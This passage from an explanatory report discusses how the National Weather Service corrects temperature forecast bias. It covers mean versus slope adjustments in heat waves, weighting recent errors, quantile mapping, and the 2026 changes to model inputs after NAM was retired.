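The adjustment in the tails makes the largest difference in the heat-wave example. The hot forecast is 18 degrees above the sample mean, so an error of 0.1 in a fitted slope moves the corrected value by 1.8 degrees. A mean adjustment avoids this error because it has no fitted slope, and it gives 35°C, compared with 36.8°C from a line with a slope of 1.1. However, a model that really does run too cool on the hottest days needs a slope, because a mean adjustment will leave part of that error.

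Giving older days less weight makes the mean bias more current. Suppose the model's cold bias had shrunk steadily from 3 degrees to 1 over the 60 days. Equal weights give an estimate of 2 degrees. If each day counts 5% less than the day after it, the estimate is about 1.5 degrees, and the corrected forecast is 34.5°C. That is still 1.5 degrees too hot, but the forecast corrected with the line was off by 3.8 degrees.

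This weighting again favors recent days, as the earlier design did. An exponentially weighted bias term with a forgetting factor of 0.05 uses errors that are 20 days old on average. When quantile mapping replaced that term for hourly temperatures, all days in the sample counted equally, so the average age in a 60-day sample was 30 days.

The notice doesn't explain how the current forecast enters the sample. The simplest reading is that it is added to the past forecasts, which widens their distribution and makes an unusual value slightly less extreme. In the example, quantile mapping would change a forecast of 25°C to 28.0°C without this step and to 27.6°C with it.

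The Weather Service gave no reason for removing ACCESS and published no accuracy scores in the notice. It made all five changes at once, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects. One of the AI inputs, AIGFS, had also changed the day before. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-68* (2026) announced version 1.1 for 27 July. A 60-day sample would have contained errors from the old version until late September, though the new weighting would have reduced their influence sooner.

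### Changes after the repair

In early November 2026 the US government shut down NAM, one of the models in the 335-station test. Wulfeck (2026), in *NOAA shuts down longtime and at times controversial model*, reports that the Rapid Refresh Forecast System replaced it. Manikin and Rudack had already finished the work to add the new system to the blend and planned to stop using NAM when the new system became operational.

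Products built on a single model had no such fallback. The Weather Service withdrew its text tables of winds and temperatures at flight altitudes because NAM, which supplied their data, was discontinued (AIN, *NWS Retired Text-Based Winds and Temperatures Aloft Tables for U.S. Nov 3*, 2026).

The Weather Service planned to release the next major version, 5.1, in autumn 2026, partly to reduce biases during seasonal transitions. It does not appear to have issued a release notice by early December, so the July repair seems to be the latest change to the temperature correction. The first heat wave of 2027 will be the repaired correction's first test on the kind of day that Manikin and Rudack described.
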